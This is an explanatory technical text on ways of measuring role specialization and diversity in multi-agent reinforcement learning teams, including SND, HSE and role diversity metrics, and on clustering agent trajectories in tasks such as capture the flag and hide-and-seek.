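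Many earlier measures of this kind used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another way to compare distributions. Bettini and colleagues avoid it because it grows without limit as the policies become more certain. For the +1 and −1 robots, the KL divergence is 2 if the spread is 1 but 200 if the spread is 0.1, while the Wasserstein distance is 2 in both cases. Policies often become more certain during training, so a KL-based measure could rise even though the robots' average actions are no further apart.

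The researchers tested SND on a task where they knew the right answer. They assigned goals to four simulated robots and varied how many robots shared a goal. Teams with one to four distinct goals all reached the same reward, but SND fell as more robots shared a goal and came close to zero when all four had the same one. The test is a reasonable validation, but an easy one, because the researchers had built the division of goals into the reward.

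SND has two weaknesses that this test could not show. First, its scale depends on the action space, so a value of 1.33 for robots that choose a speed can't be compared with a value from a game where agents choose a force. The second weakness matters more for teams with strong roles. Bettini and colleagues sample observations from play to avoid querying a policy in situations it has never encountered. But the formula also queries each robot's policy on its teammates' observations, and a robot trained at the north gate has rarely seen what the robots at the south gate see. The actions its policy chooses there may be close to arbitrary, and SND would count them as diversity.

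An older measure turns the same pairwise distances into a number differently. In 2000 the roboticist Balch proposed hierarchic social entropy, or HSE, which Bettini and colleagues write as

$$\mathrm{HSE} = \int_0^\infty E(l)\,dl.$$

For each level $l$, agents whose behavior differs by no more than $l$ go into the same group, and $E(l)$ is the entropy of the group sizes, or the uncertainty about which group a randomly chosen agent belongs to. Balch's own measure of this difference compared the agents' actions over all states and assumed that an agent always does the same thing in the same state. The four patrol robots form two groups of two at every level below 2, with an entropy of 1 bit, and a single group at every level from 2 upward, with an entropy of 0. The HSE is therefore 2 × 1 = 2.

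HSE and SND differ when the team grows. If the owners add four more robots, two per gate, the groups are still equal in size and HSE stays at 2, but SND falls to 1.14 because more of the pairs now match. For $n$ agents in $n_c$ equal groups, all at distance $x$ from each other, Bettini and colleagues derive

$$\mathrm{SND} = x\,\frac{n(n_c-1)}{n_c(n-1)}.$$

They checked this by training teams in which half the robots had one goal and half had the other, with six seeds for each team size. The formula column below uses the distance of 1.49 measured with two robots.

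| Robots | SND, measured | SND, from the formula | HSE, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.65 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.76 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1.91 |

HSE should have stayed at 1.49, but it rose slightly because robots with the same goal had learned slightly different policies, and HSE adds up such small differences. Bettini and colleagues present the fall in SND as useful because it reflects redundancy. But it can mislead an analyst who is studying roles, since SND drops by almost half from the two-robot team to the eight-robot team while the division of labor stays the same.

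### What an average over pairs hides

Suppose one agent in a team of $n$ has a special role and all the others behave identically, at distance $x$ from it. SND is then $2x/n$, which is $0.4x$ in a team of five but $0.02x$ in a team of 100, where an analyst could easily mistake it for noise. The table of distances between all pairs of agents is more informative than its mean, because the specialist's row stands out however large the team is.

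Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found a goalkeeper in this way. They trained five physically identical players with a shared reward to play simulated soccer against scripted opponents. In the table of pairwise distances, one player was far from the other four. Recordings showed that it stayed in its own goal area and intercepted attacks. When the researchers computed what it would do in its teammates' positions, it still tended to head for its own goal. The distances showed which player was different, but the researchers had to watch the matches to learn that it was keeping goal.

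The training method set this team's total diversity, though. Each player's policy was the sum of a part that all players shared and a part of its own, and the method rescaled the individual parts so that SND always equaled a target. It didn't determine that one player would account for so much of the diversity, or that this player would stand in goal, so the goalkeeper is still evidence of a learned role. The published examples are teams in which a goalkeeper appeared, so they don't show how often one does.

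In the same experiments, more diversity was not always better. In two-a-side matches without kicking, a target SND of 0.2 produced stronger teams than 0.1 or 0.5. Five-a-side kicking teams without a target drifted to very high SND and failed to learn the task. Players with very different policies may have learned less from each other.

An average over time can hide a role too. In one task in *System Neural Diversity*, two robots of different sizes, joined by a rigid bar, had to pass through a wall with one large and one small gap. Robots with separate policies learned to line up with the right gaps, while robots with a shared policy never got through. But the SND of the robots with separate policies fell during training, because they needed to behave differently only while lining up. An analyst who saw only the drop in SND might conclude that the roles were fading.

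### Measuring large teams

A team of four has 6 pairs of agents, and a team of 500 has 124,750, so SND becomes slow to compute for large teams. Ray (2026), in *Graph-SND*, averages over only some of the pairs. The analyst supplies a graph, a set of links between agents with weights $w_{ij}$, and computes

$$\mathrm{SND}_G = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in G} w_{ij}\,d(i,j)}{\sum_{(i,j)\in G} w_{ij}}.$$

With equal weights, this measure is ordinary SND if every pair is linked and an estimate of SND if only a random tenth of the pairs are. If the analyst samples $m$ pairs at random and no distance exceeds $D_{\max}$, the error is at most $D_{\max}\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2m}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 100 agents, sampling 495 of the 4,950 pairs keeps the error below about 6% of $D_{\max}$ in at least 95% of samples.

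In practice, the estimates were much closer than that. During a training run with 100 agents, the sampled and full values overlapped at every point that Ray logged, and sampling took about a tenth of the time. With 500 agents, sampling cut the time per measurement from 15.5 seconds to 1.6. Estimates from random graphs that give every agent the same number of links stayed within 0.13% of full SND. The largest case used 2,250 of the 124,750 pairs.

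Ray points out that with a fixed graph, the measure can be zero for a team whose members differ. Suppose the graph links only patrol robots that are close enough to talk by radio, so robots 1 and 2 at the north gate are linked, as are robots 3 and 4 at the south gate. The robots in each linked pair behave alike, so the measure is 0, although full SND is 1.33. If the graph linked only robots at different gates, the measure would be 2. Ray regards the zero as correct when the links stand for the interactions that matter. But it can mislead an analyst who is looking for roles, because agents with different roles may well have the least contact with each other.

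### When all agents share one policy

Both SND and HSE compare policies, so they miss every division of labor that comes from the agents' situations. Suppose all four patrol robots run the same policy, with no memory and no agent number as input. For any observation $o$, $\pi_1(o) = \pi_2(o) = \pi_3(o) = \pi_4(o)$, so every Wasserstein distance is 0 and SND is 0. If the shared policy is "go to the nearest gate" and two robots start near each gate, they still divide the work perfectly, and the specialization for that night is 1 bit.

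The conditions about memory and agent numbers matter because they change what counts as the same observation. Two robots with identical networks may react differently to the same camera image if one of them remembers an alarm, but the difference disappears if the analyst feeds both the same history. Similarly, when robots share a network that receives an agent number, SND is 0 if the analyst copies robot 3's whole input to robot 1, including the number 3, but can be positive if each robot keeps its own number. A report of SND for a team that shares a network should state which inputs the analyst copied between robots.

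Bettini and colleagues apply SND only to teams whose members have separate parameters, but one of their experiments shows what it misses in a team that shares them. Two identical robots carry a bar with an off-center weight through a gap. Teams with a shared policy earned as much reward as teams with separate policies, apparently because each robot could infer from its own motion and position which end of the bar it was holding. When the researchers added noise to the robots' observations, the shared-policy teams lost more reward than the separate-policy teams. SND may therefore still be useful here, because it distinguishes roles that agents would keep if their observations became unreliable from roles that depend on those observations.

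SND can't be used on the hiders in hide-and-seek because they share parameters, and the observations that Baker and colleagues list (positions, range sensors, team membership, time left) include no agent number. Any roles have to come from where each hider stands and what it remembers. Teams of two and three locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a lone hider, but only about 63% and 45% as many per hider. The hiders may have gotten in each other's way, or a lone hider may already have locked most of the boxes, leaving little for teammates to add.

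Counting how often each hider moves and locks each box would help show how the hiders divide the work. If each hider moves and locks its own boxes and rarely handles the others', they are dividing the boxes. If one hider pushes a box and another locks it, they are dividing the steps. The published totals are the same in both cases.

### Role diversity from actions, views and value

Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, define three distances between agents and average each over all pairs. They developed these measures to choose training methods for teams in StarCraft battles, but an analyst can also apply them to a team that has already been trained.

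The action-based distance starts from the average of an agent's action probabilities over a window of $2n+1$ steps around time $T$:

$$r^a_T = \frac{1}{2n+1}\sum_{t=T-n}^{T+n}\pi^a_t.$$

The distance between two agents is the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between their averages over a window of time. Hu and colleagues explain the window with the example of two soccer players passing a ball back and forth. At any moment one kicks while the other waits, but over a longer period they do the same thing, so they have the same role.

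Each agent's probabilities come from the steps it went through, so this distance can be positive even for agents that share a policy. If the patrol robots choose which gate to watch at each step, with the 0.9 and 0.1 shares from before, the distance between a north robot and a south robot is 3.5 (using natural logarithms), and the average over the six pairs is 2.3. If the robots never changed gates, the distance between a north robot and a south robot would be infinite. Bettini and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because of this problem with the KL divergence.

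Hu and colleagues tracked this measure during a battle of four marines against three zealots. It was high while the marines looked for good positions, fell when they all fired at the same enemy, and rose again when the enemy broke up their formation. Averaging over the whole battle would have hidden these changes, so it's better to plot the measure over time for teams whose roles come and go.

The trajectory-based distance is based on how much of the map two agents can both see. Two agents that act similarly may still be in different places, where their views overlap little. Hu and colleagues set the distance equal to the percentage of overlap, so agents that stay together get the largest distance when they should get the smallest. This probably explains an apparent contradiction in their advice. They write that agents don't need to communicate when trajectory-based diversity is below 30%,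 but they call the diversity big in their example of a battle where communication isn't needed. The advice makes sense if the 30% refers to overlap. Subtracting the overlap from 1 would correct the measure.

The contribution-based distance uses the value that the learning algorithm assigns to each agent, which is its estimate of that agent's share of future team reward:

$$d(i,j) = \frac{|v_i - v_j|}{\max_k v_k}.$$

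In their text, Hu and colleagues instead describe the denominator as the largest difference between any two agents' values. With values of 10 and 10.1, the formula gives a distance of 0.01, but the text's version gives 1. Both versions require the value estimates as well as the recordings. The estimates depend on how well the algorithm divides credit among the agents, so an agent may have a high value because it was close to the action when the reward came.

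| Measure | What it compares | Patrol team | Can it be positive for a shared policy? | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialization | Each agent's use of time and the team average | 0.53 bits | Yes | Recordings |
| HSE | Groups of agents with similar policies | 2 | No | Running the policies |
| SND | Action distributions at the same observations | 1.33 | No | Running the policies |
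| Action-based distance | Average action probabilities over a period | 2.3 | Yes | Action probabilities from play |
| View overlap | What two agents can see at the same time | Depends on sensor range | Yes | Recordings and sensor ranges |
| Contribution-based distance | Estimated value of each agent | Depends on the value estimates | Yes | The value networks |

The "no" entries assume agents without memory or agent numbers. Computing both specialization and SND for a team is more useful than choosing one. High specialization with an SND of 0 means the agents divide the work by situation. A team can also have high SND with no specialization, for instance when one robot patrols clockwise and another counterclockwise, so that they spend equal time at both gates.

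### Roles that training puts there

Many algorithms train agents to have roles, and their papers often include pictures of agents colored by role. Among the well-known methods, according to *R3DM* (Goel, Omama et al., 2025), ROMA learns a role for each agent from its observations and past actions, RODE gives each role its own subset of the possible actions, and ACORM learns roles that separate different patterns of behavior. If an algorithm prevents two agents from using the same actions, their action frequencies will differ, and a plot of those frequencies confirms only that the restriction worked.

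R3DM is the clearest example, because its reward closely resembles the measure of specialization. Goel and colleagues were concerned about cases like two drones facing two fires. The drones see much the same thing at the start, so a method that infers roles from past behavior gives them the same role, and both fly to the same fire. R3DM sorts the agents into a fixed number of roles and adds two rewards. One grows with the KL divergence between an agent's action distribution in its current role and its average action distribution over all roles. The other grows when knowing an agent's role helps a model predict what that agent will observe next.

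The mutual information in the patrol example is also the average KL divergence between each robot's use of time and the team's average. An analyst who used it to measure specialization in a team trained with R3DM would be measuring something very close to what the algorithm was designed to increase. A high value would be expected, and the number of roles would be the number the designers set.

The gains in performance are better evidence. Goel and colleagues report win rates up to 20% higher than those of other methods in StarCraft battles, which suggests that the added role reward helps agents find strategies that work. This result doesn't show that the agents would have specialized without the reward, or what any particular role is for.

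*ExRole* has the same circularity. It studies teams of language models that answer questions by searching for documents, and describes each recorded turn by 30 numbers, such as how often the agent has searched so far. A network turns these numbers into an embedding, and an algorithm groups the embeddings. A fixed set of rules then turns each group into a written instruction, giving every group a different type of role as far as possible. The agents receive these instructions in their prompts and train further with them. A picture of agents with distinct roles after this training is partly evidence that language models follow instructions.

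The controls in *ExRole* are more persuasive than such a picture. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, a team with roles derived from its recordings answered 31.5% of the questions exactly right, compared with 20.0% for a team without roles and 16.5% for a single agent. Teams with hand-written roles, random roles, or derived roles that the researchers had shuffled did no better than the team without roles. So the content of the roles and which agent gets which role both affect the score. But the comparison can't show that the roles already existed in the original recordings, because the grouping algorithm would have returned groups for any set of turns.

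The same caution applies to a team with an SND target and to one whose engineers wrote "you are the planner" into a prompt. The analyst has to check both the prompts and the reward terms, and treat whatever they require as known in advance. For the soccer team, this included the amount of diversity but not that there would be a goalkeeper.

### Cleaners, eaters and an idle helper

In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained small language models to play Cleanup, a game in which seven agents share a river and an orchard. The river gets dirty, and apples regrow only while the dirt stays below a threshold. Eating apples earns reward and cleaning earns none, so at least one agent has to give up eating for the team to do well. The agents had no role labels or role rewards, and all seven were trained on the total number of apples the team ate.

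Every agent used the same frozen 4-billion-parameter model, and each had its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. At each decision, the agent picked a letter from a menu of feasible options, such as eating a certain apple or cleaning a certain patch of dirt, and a program carried out the movements. The team ate no apples before training and an average of 93 per 150-step episode afterwards.

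The trained team had three eaters with about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaners with none, and one agent that hardly moved, which Mao and Perrault call a helper. Maps of where the agents spent their time support these roles, showing the eaters in the rows of the orchard and the cleaners along the river. Some agents must have been cleaning, since otherwise the apples would have stopped growing.

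The apple counts don't match the reported team average, though. Three eaters with at least 57 apples each would have eaten at least 171, almost twice that average. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the counts may come from an unusually good episode or a longer one. This casts more doubt on the exact numbers than on the pattern, because the maps are separate evidence. Mao and Perrault also note that they checked the assignment of roles on only one seed. In a comparison over five seeds, the number of apples varied a lot for some models, for example 105.7 with a standard deviation of 50.7, so agents in other runs may have divided the work differently or not at all.

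The comparison teams show how much the result depended on the set-up. With one adapter for all seven agents, the team ate 0.1 apples on average. In some training rounds it reached about 55 and then fell back, as if the single adapter could learn to clean or to eat but lost one skill while learning the other. In another version, each agent kept its private adapter but wrote its actions as free text instead of choosing from a menu. All seven agents then ate apples, and a different agent ate the most from one episode to the next. Specialization pooled across episodes would be low for that team even if single episodes looked uneven, as with the robots that draw lots at dusk.

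The shared adapter probably failed because learning was difficult, not because a shared policy can't express different roles. The Cleanup prompt that Mao and Perrault print gives each agent its own number and position, so a shared adapter could in principle learn that agents 0, 4 and 5 should clean. In hide-and-seek, a shared network was enough for several hiders to build a shelter together, but the hiders played hundreds of millions of episodes in all, while Mao and Perrault's training used only four recorded episodes per round.

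The motionless helper also shows a weakness in the measure of specialization. An idle agent makes a team look more specialized because it behaves differently from the others. If the eaters only ate and the cleaners only cleaned, the six of them would score 1 bit. Adding an agent that only stands still would raise the score to 1.45 bits.

Mao and Perrault found a more extreme case in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soups. In one kitchen layout, each cook could reach everything needed to make a soup alone. One cook loaded onions in about 69% of its choices and also did every later step, while the other waited in 72% of its choices. They never passed each other anything, and each could deliver soups when the researchers placed it alone in the kitchen. The team earned a high reward, and a measure of specialization would also have been high. Analysts can reduce this problem by also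 computing specialization without the idle steps and reporting how much of the time each agent was idle alongside it.

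## Grouping trajectories into clusters

A clustering algorithm sorts the recordings into groups of similar ones, and an analyst watches a few from each group to find out what they have in common. Because the analyst doesn't have to decide which events to count before seeing any results, this can turn up a strategy that nobody thought to look for. But someone still has to define "similar", and a strategy that the definition leaves out won't get a group of its own.

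A *cluster* is a group of trajectories, or pieces of trajectories, that an algorithm puts together because their features or embeddings are close. An *embedding* is a short list of numbers that a model computes to represent a trajectory. In a typical analysis, the analyst cuts the recordings into segments, describes each segment with features, trains a model that compresses the features into an embedding, chooses how many clusters to look for, watches segments from each cluster, and names the clusters.

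### Cutting and describing the recordings

In a well-known example, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018; a version later appeared in *Science*). Two teams of two players try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can send opponents back to base by tagging them. The agents saw only the images on their own screens and trained for about 450,000 games.

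The researchers cut the games into two-second segments, following earlier models of mouse behavior. Agents act 15 times a second, so each segment covers 30 steps, and each game gives 150 segments per player. The segment length limits what a cluster can describe. If a patrol robot takes ten minutes to walk around a compound, a two-second segment shows little more than whether it is walking or standing. A segment covering the whole night shows the route, but it would hardly change if the robot left the gate unguarded for ten minutes.

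Jaderberg and colleagues described each step with 56 yes-or-no features taken from the game's internal state, such as which kind of room the player is in, whether it can see its teammate, who holds each flag, and whether the player has just tagged someone. A 30-step segment is then a table of 30 × 56 = 1,680 zeros and ones.

The researchers wrote this list of features, and it already contains much of what a human player would consider important, so the clusters partly reflect human judgment. A cluster for "waiting in the opponents' base" forms easily when one of the features is "in the opponents' base". The agents can jump, but none of the 56 features records jumping, so the clusters would not directly show a team using jumps as signals.

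### Compressing the segments

Jaderberg and colleagues compressed the segments with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder network turns each segment's 1,680 zeros and ones into an embedding of 128 numbers, and its decoder network is trained to rebuild the segment from that embedding. Training also pushes the 128 numbers toward a standard bell curve, so that segments with nearby embeddings tend to look alike.

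The researchers trained one autoencoder on segments from all the versions of the agent they wanted to compare. They then fitted a mixture of 32 bell-shaped distributions to the embeddings of 400,000 segments. Each distribution is a cluster, and each segment belongs to the one most likely to have produced it. Using the same clusters for every checkpoint makes it possible to compare them over time. If the researchers had clustered each checkpoint separately, cluster 7 at one checkpoint would have been unrelated to cluster 7 at the next.

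The clusters also depend on what the encoder has to predict. In *ExRole*, which studies language-model teams that search for documents, the encoder predicts the agent's next action, how useful its later evidence will be, and the episode's final return. Two turns in which the agents were doing the same thing may therefore end up far apart because one episode was going well and the other badly. This suits a method that derives roles to raise scores, but an analyst who wants to describe what a team does would have to check that a cluster isn't just a collection of turns from failing episodes.

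### Tactics that came and went in capture the flag

The clusters included several tactics that human players also use. One is opponent base camping, where a player waits in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. Jaderberg and colleagues saw it only in agents whose networks combined a fast part with a slower one. Other clusters describe an agent's circumstances more than its choices. One is respawning, when a player tagged by an opponent waits to return to the game. If a team's share of respawning segments rises, its opponents are tagging it more often, but the team may not have changed its strategy.

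Because all checkpoints shared the same clusters, the researchers could plot how often each behavior occurred during training. Base camping appeared early. Following a teammate carrying the flag became very common midway through training and then almost disappeared. Home base defense became more frequent again toward the end.

It's unclear why the agents stopped following each other. Jaderberg and colleagues link home defense to the rewards, which evolved during training. The penalty for a capture by the opponents had doubled by the late phase. The timing fits this explanation, but the agents' skill and training opponents changed over the same games, and the clusters can't separate the effects of these changes. Every version of the agent was also recorded against the same pair of scripted players, so its behavior may differ against other opponents.

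The researchers also summarized each version of the agent by the share of its play that falls into each of the 32 clusters, which they call a behavioral fingerprint. They compared fingerprints with the Hellinger distance,

$$H(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k\big(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{q_k}\big)^2},$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of cluster $k$ in the two fingerprints. The distance is 0 for identical fingerprints and 1 for fingerprints with no cluster in common. A team that splits its time evenly between two clusters is 0.32 away from a team that splits it 90 to 10. By this measure, human players most resembled the agents after 200,000 games, so the agents' style moved away from human play during the rest of training.

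Fingerprints, like position counts on a grid, discard the order of events. The distance also treats all clusters as equally different, so a shift between two nearly identical clusters counts as much as a shift from defense to attack.

### Separating the team's behavior from each member's

A cluster of one player's segments doesn't show what the team did together. Omidshafiei and colleagues built MOHBA (Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer) to represent the team and each member at once. For each full-episode trajectory $\tau$, it produces a joint embedding $z_\omega$ that summarizes what the team did and a local embedding $z_\alpha^i$ that summarizes what agent $i$ did. Each embedding is a list of four or eight numbers.

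The model assumes that the team's behavior influences each agent's behavior, which in turn determines the agent's actions. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t,i}\log\pi^i(a_t^i\mid s_t,z_\alpha^i)\Big]-\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_\alpha^i\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z_\alpha^i\mid z_\omega)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_\omega\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z_\omega)\big)\Big]\Big).$$

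The first term measures how well the model predicts every agent's recorded actions from the state $s_t$ and that agent's embedding. Suppose a patrol robot stands halfway between the gates at dusk. The model can't tell from the state alone where the robot will go, so it predicts well only if the embedding records which gate the robot chose that night.

The next term uses the KL divergence to compare the embedding $q$ that the model infers from the trajectory with the embedding $p$ that it predicts from the team's behavior alone. This ties each agent's embedding to the joint one. For example, if the joint embedding encodes that robots 1 and 2 went north, the model should predict an embedding for robot 3 that encodes "south". The last term keeps the joint embeddings close to a general distribution, and $\beta$ sets the weight of both KL terms.

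Omidshafiei and colleagues chose a mixture of eight bell curves for this general distribution because it produces clearly visible clusters. The model is therefore mildly biased toward separate groups, so behavior that varies smoothly might still look somewhat clumped.

They compared MOHBA with a network that learns only to predict the next action and with a plain variational autoencoder that has a joint embedding but no local ones. To measure how well each model kept similar trajectories together, they grouped the joint embeddings with K-means, which looks for the $K$ groups with the smallest total squared distance between the members and their group's average. The tightness figures below give the average distance between a trajectory and the mean trajectory of its cluster. Lower is better in every column.

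| Task | Model | Action-prediction loss | Tightness, 4 clusters | 8 clusters | 16 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | Next-action network | 4.8 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Hill climbing | Plain autoencoder | 6.9 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Hill climbing | MOHBA | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Coordination game | Next-action network | 2.9 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Coordination game | Plain autoencoder | 5.0 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
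| Coordination game | MOHBA | 2.4 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

MOHBA predicts actions much better than the plain autoencoder, but its clusters are no tighter. Part of this improvement may come from embedding size, since in hill climbing MOHBA predicts actions using three local embeddings, one per agent, while the plain autoencoder has a single embedding for the whole team. Omidshafiei and colleagues found that larger embeddings improve prediction more than changes to $\beta$ do. The plain autoencoder also separated the three joint behaviors in the coordination game, so it seems good enough for an analyst who only wants to group whole-team trajectories.

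MOHBA's advantage is that the analyst can read the local and joint embeddings together. In the coordination game, each agent's local embeddings form two clusters, one per region, but the joint embeddings form only three, because the agents rarely settled on the unrewarded (B, B). In one training run, the joint behavior kept switching between two clusters. The local embeddings showed that agent 0 had settled on one region while agent 1 kept switching between regions.

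Clusters could be interpreted the same way for simulated robots whose limbs are separate agents. In one cluster of medium-return episodes from a four-legged "ant" with one agent per leg, one leg walked fairly well while the other three stayed still. The still legs resemble the idle cook in Overcooked.

The choice of trajectories also affects the clusters. The researchers recorded trajectories throughout training, partly to see how behavior emerged, so one of the hill-climbing clusters contains agents that hadn't yet learned to climb any particular hill. In a running task with a two-agent "cheetah", 93% of the recorded episodes earned less than half of the highest return. Clusters from such data mostly describe how agents fail. Anyone who wants to know how a finished team behaves should probably cluster its episodes separately.

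The embeddings also lose information. Omidshafiei and colleagues sorted the hill-climbing episodes into five classes by how far apart the agents ended up, then trained a small network to predict the class from the joint embedding. The network was right 54% of the time, which is well above chance for five classes. But an analyst who used only the embedding would often be wrong about how far apart the agents finished, which is a basic fact about a three-agent team.

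### Testing the clusters on hide-and-seek

A better test uses agents that other people trained and labeled. OpenAI had published hide-and-seek checkpoints labeled by training phase. Omidshafiei and colleagues took four of them, labeled running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defense, and recorded 100 games with each. They shuffled the 400 trajectories and trained MOHBA on them without the labels. When they then colored the embeddings by checkpoint, the groups matched the labels well, both for the whole team and for individual agents.

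The fort-building and ramp-defense games lay slightly closer together than the ramp-use and ramp-defense games, although ramp use comes between the other two in training. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest that this is because the seekers have trouble reaching the hiders in both fort building and ramp defense. This explanation is plausible, and a chronological list of phases would not show the similarity.

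But the labels describe checkpoints, and nobody labeled individual games. A game from the "fort building" checkpoint carries that label even if the seekers catch the hiders before the hiders finish a fort. The result therefore shows that MOHBA can tell four policies apart, but the groups could have been separated by any consistent difference between the policies, which may include how fast the agents move or how often they turn. To show that the clusters follow the strategies, a person would have to label individual games without knowing which checkpoint they came from.

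The four checkpoints also made the task easier than an analyst's usual work, because each supplied a quarter of the data and all four strategies strongly affect the positions of boxes and ramps. The checkpoints didn't include the last two phases of hide-and-seek, box surfing and the defense against it. Box surfing would have been the most informative test of whether clustering can find what the object counts miss, because it barely showed in those counts.

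### Choosing the number of clusters

Tightness alone can't determine how many clusters to use, because it almost always improves as clusters are added. If every trajectory had its own cluster, the distance to the cluster's mean would be 0. Analysts therefore look for the point where adding clusters improves tightness only slightly. In the coordination game, going from 4 to 16 clusters improved MOHBA's figure only from 0.18 to 0.16, which fits a task with three joint behaviors. In hill climbing, the same change improved it from 0.46 to 0.17, and 16 clusters are still too few for the 27 ways to assign agents to hills.

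Settings that seem unrelated to the number of clusters can also change it. Omidshafiei and colleagues saw more joint clusters in the cheetah task with larger embeddings, and the clusters overlapped more with a larger $\beta$. The main clusters remained under these changes, which is better evidence for them than any single run.

Another popular method looks at stability. As von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering Stability*, describes it, the analyst chooses the number of clusters that gives the most stable results. In a common version, the analyst draws many random samples from the recordings, clusters each one, and measures how often two clusterings disagree:

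$$d(C,C') = \min_{\rho}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[C(x_j)\neq\rho(C'(x_j))\big].$$

Here $C(x_j)$ is the cluster of episode $x_j$ in the first clustering, $C'(x_j)$ is its cluster in the second, and $\rho$ renumbers the clusters so that the two clusterings match as well as possible. The analyst averages $d$ over many pairs of samples and repeats this for each number of clusters. A high average suggests that the groups depend on which episodes were sampled.

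A low average is weaker evidence. Suppose nights at the compound differ only in how far beyond the fence the robots walk, and this distance is spread evenly between 0 and 100 meters. Two clusters would be very stable, since nearly every sample would divide at about 50 meters. But the robots don't have two strategies, and the division appears only because the method was asked for two groups.

### How eight nights disappear

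A clustering can also be stable when it hides a strategy that matters. Suppose the patrol robots begin each night by walking around the fence, clockwise on half of the 1,000 nights and anticlockwise on the other half. The owners describe each night with two features, the direction (0 for clockwise, 1 for anticlockwise) and the north-gate share, which is the fraction of guarding time the robots spend at the north gate. The share is normally 0.5, but on 8 nights, 4 of each direction, all the robots stay at the north gate and the share is 1.0.

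K-means with two clusters can separate the nights by direction. Each cluster then has 496 normal nights and 4 bad ones, with an average north-gate share of 0.504. The squared error is

$$2\times\big(496\times0.004^2+4\times0.496^2\big)\approx 2.0.$$

The algorithm could instead separate the 8 bad nights from the 992 normal ones. Both clusters would then be half clockwise and half anticlockwise, and every night would lie 0.5 from its cluster's average direction, giving a squared error of $1000\times0.5^2=250$. The algorithm therefore splits the nights by the direction of the walk, which the owners don't care about, and the 8 bad nights are mixed in with the normal ones.

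| Number of clusters | Best grouping | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All nights together | 252.0 |
| 2 | By direction | 2.0 |
| 3 | By direction, with 4 of the bad nights apart | 1.0 |
| 4 | By direction and north-gate share | 0 |

An analyst who looks for the point where extra clusters stop reducing the error much would choose two, because the second cluster cuts the error from 252 to 2. A third cluster would also be misleading. It would contain 4 bad nights that all have the same direction, so the analyst might report that the robots abandon the south gate only when they have walked clockwise. Stability checks wouldn't help much either. With two clusters, every sample of the nights splits by direction. With three, different samples may set apart different bad nights, but this changes the cluster of at most 8 nights in 1,000.

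The clusters depend on how the features are scaled. The north-gate share would need about 11 times its present weight for the split by gate to have the smaller error. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, as many analysts routinely do, makes the two groupings tie exactly in this example. Leaving out the direction would isolate the 8 nights, but the owners would have to know that direction doesn't matter and gates do. Real recordings are also noisier. If the north-gate share varied by 0.05 from night to night, that alone would add about 2.5 to the error, more than the 8 bad nights contribute.

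It takes less work to look at the members farthest from each cluster's center. Analysts usually watch the most typical ones. Omidshafiei and colleagues, for instance, illustrate some of their groups with the 20 trajectories nearest to a central point. In the patrol clusters, the typical nights lie 0.004 from the center and the bad nights lie 0.496 from it, so a list of each cluster's most distant members would begin with the strategy that the owners fear. This works only if the features capture that strategy, and in a large, noisy data set the list would also include many harmless oddities.

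### What a plot of the clusters can distort

Analysts often judge clusters from two-dimensional plots in which each point is a trajectory. Embeddings usually have more than two dimensions, so they have to be projected onto the plane. Omidshafiei and colleagues used principal component analysis for most of their plots. This method can shrink distances but never increase them, so two episodes that are far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the embedding, but two that look close may not be. The researchers searched for neighboring episodes in the full embedding and used the plots only for display.

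The popular method t-SNE arranges points so that each one keeps its nearest neighbors, but it distorts long distances to do so. It also expands dense groups and contracts sparse ones, so a group's area in the plot is a poor measure of how varied its members are.

Theorists have proved that t-SNE preserves round, well-separated clusters, but it can also show clusters that aren't in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which points that all lie at nearly the same distance from each other appear as two clear clusters. The paper also proves that a t-SNE plot can't place one point very far from all the others, whatever the data. If the patrol robots behaved completely differently on one night, the plot would not show how unusual that night was.

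A t-SNE plot can also hide real clusters. In *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) present real data sets with clear groups that t-SNE fails to separate. They argue that tuning the method doesn't solve the problem, because a plot that scores better on t-SNE's objective can show the clusters worse. They also find that real data often violate the assumptions behind the proofs that t-SNE preserves clusters. A t-SNE plot is useful for deciding which recordings to watch, but the analyst should compute the clusters in the embedding, as Jaderberg and colleagues did with their 128 numbers.

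### Whether the names hold up

After clustering, someone watches a few trajectories from each cluster and names what they have in common. People can find something in common in almost any ten trajectories, so it's worth checking whether other researchers would choose the same names. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, checked this for a 2023 study that had clustered the trajectories from which single agents learned. The original researchers wanted to trace an agent's decisions back to groups of training trajectories, and had named some of the groups.

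Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the cluster names in a small grid game, where an agent walks to a goal and has to avoid lava. They turned each name into a rule that a program can check. For example, a trajectory counts as "falling into lava" if it ends with a reward of −1. They accepted a name if more than 90% of a cluster's trajectories fit its rule, and they found clusters that met this threshold for all three original names.

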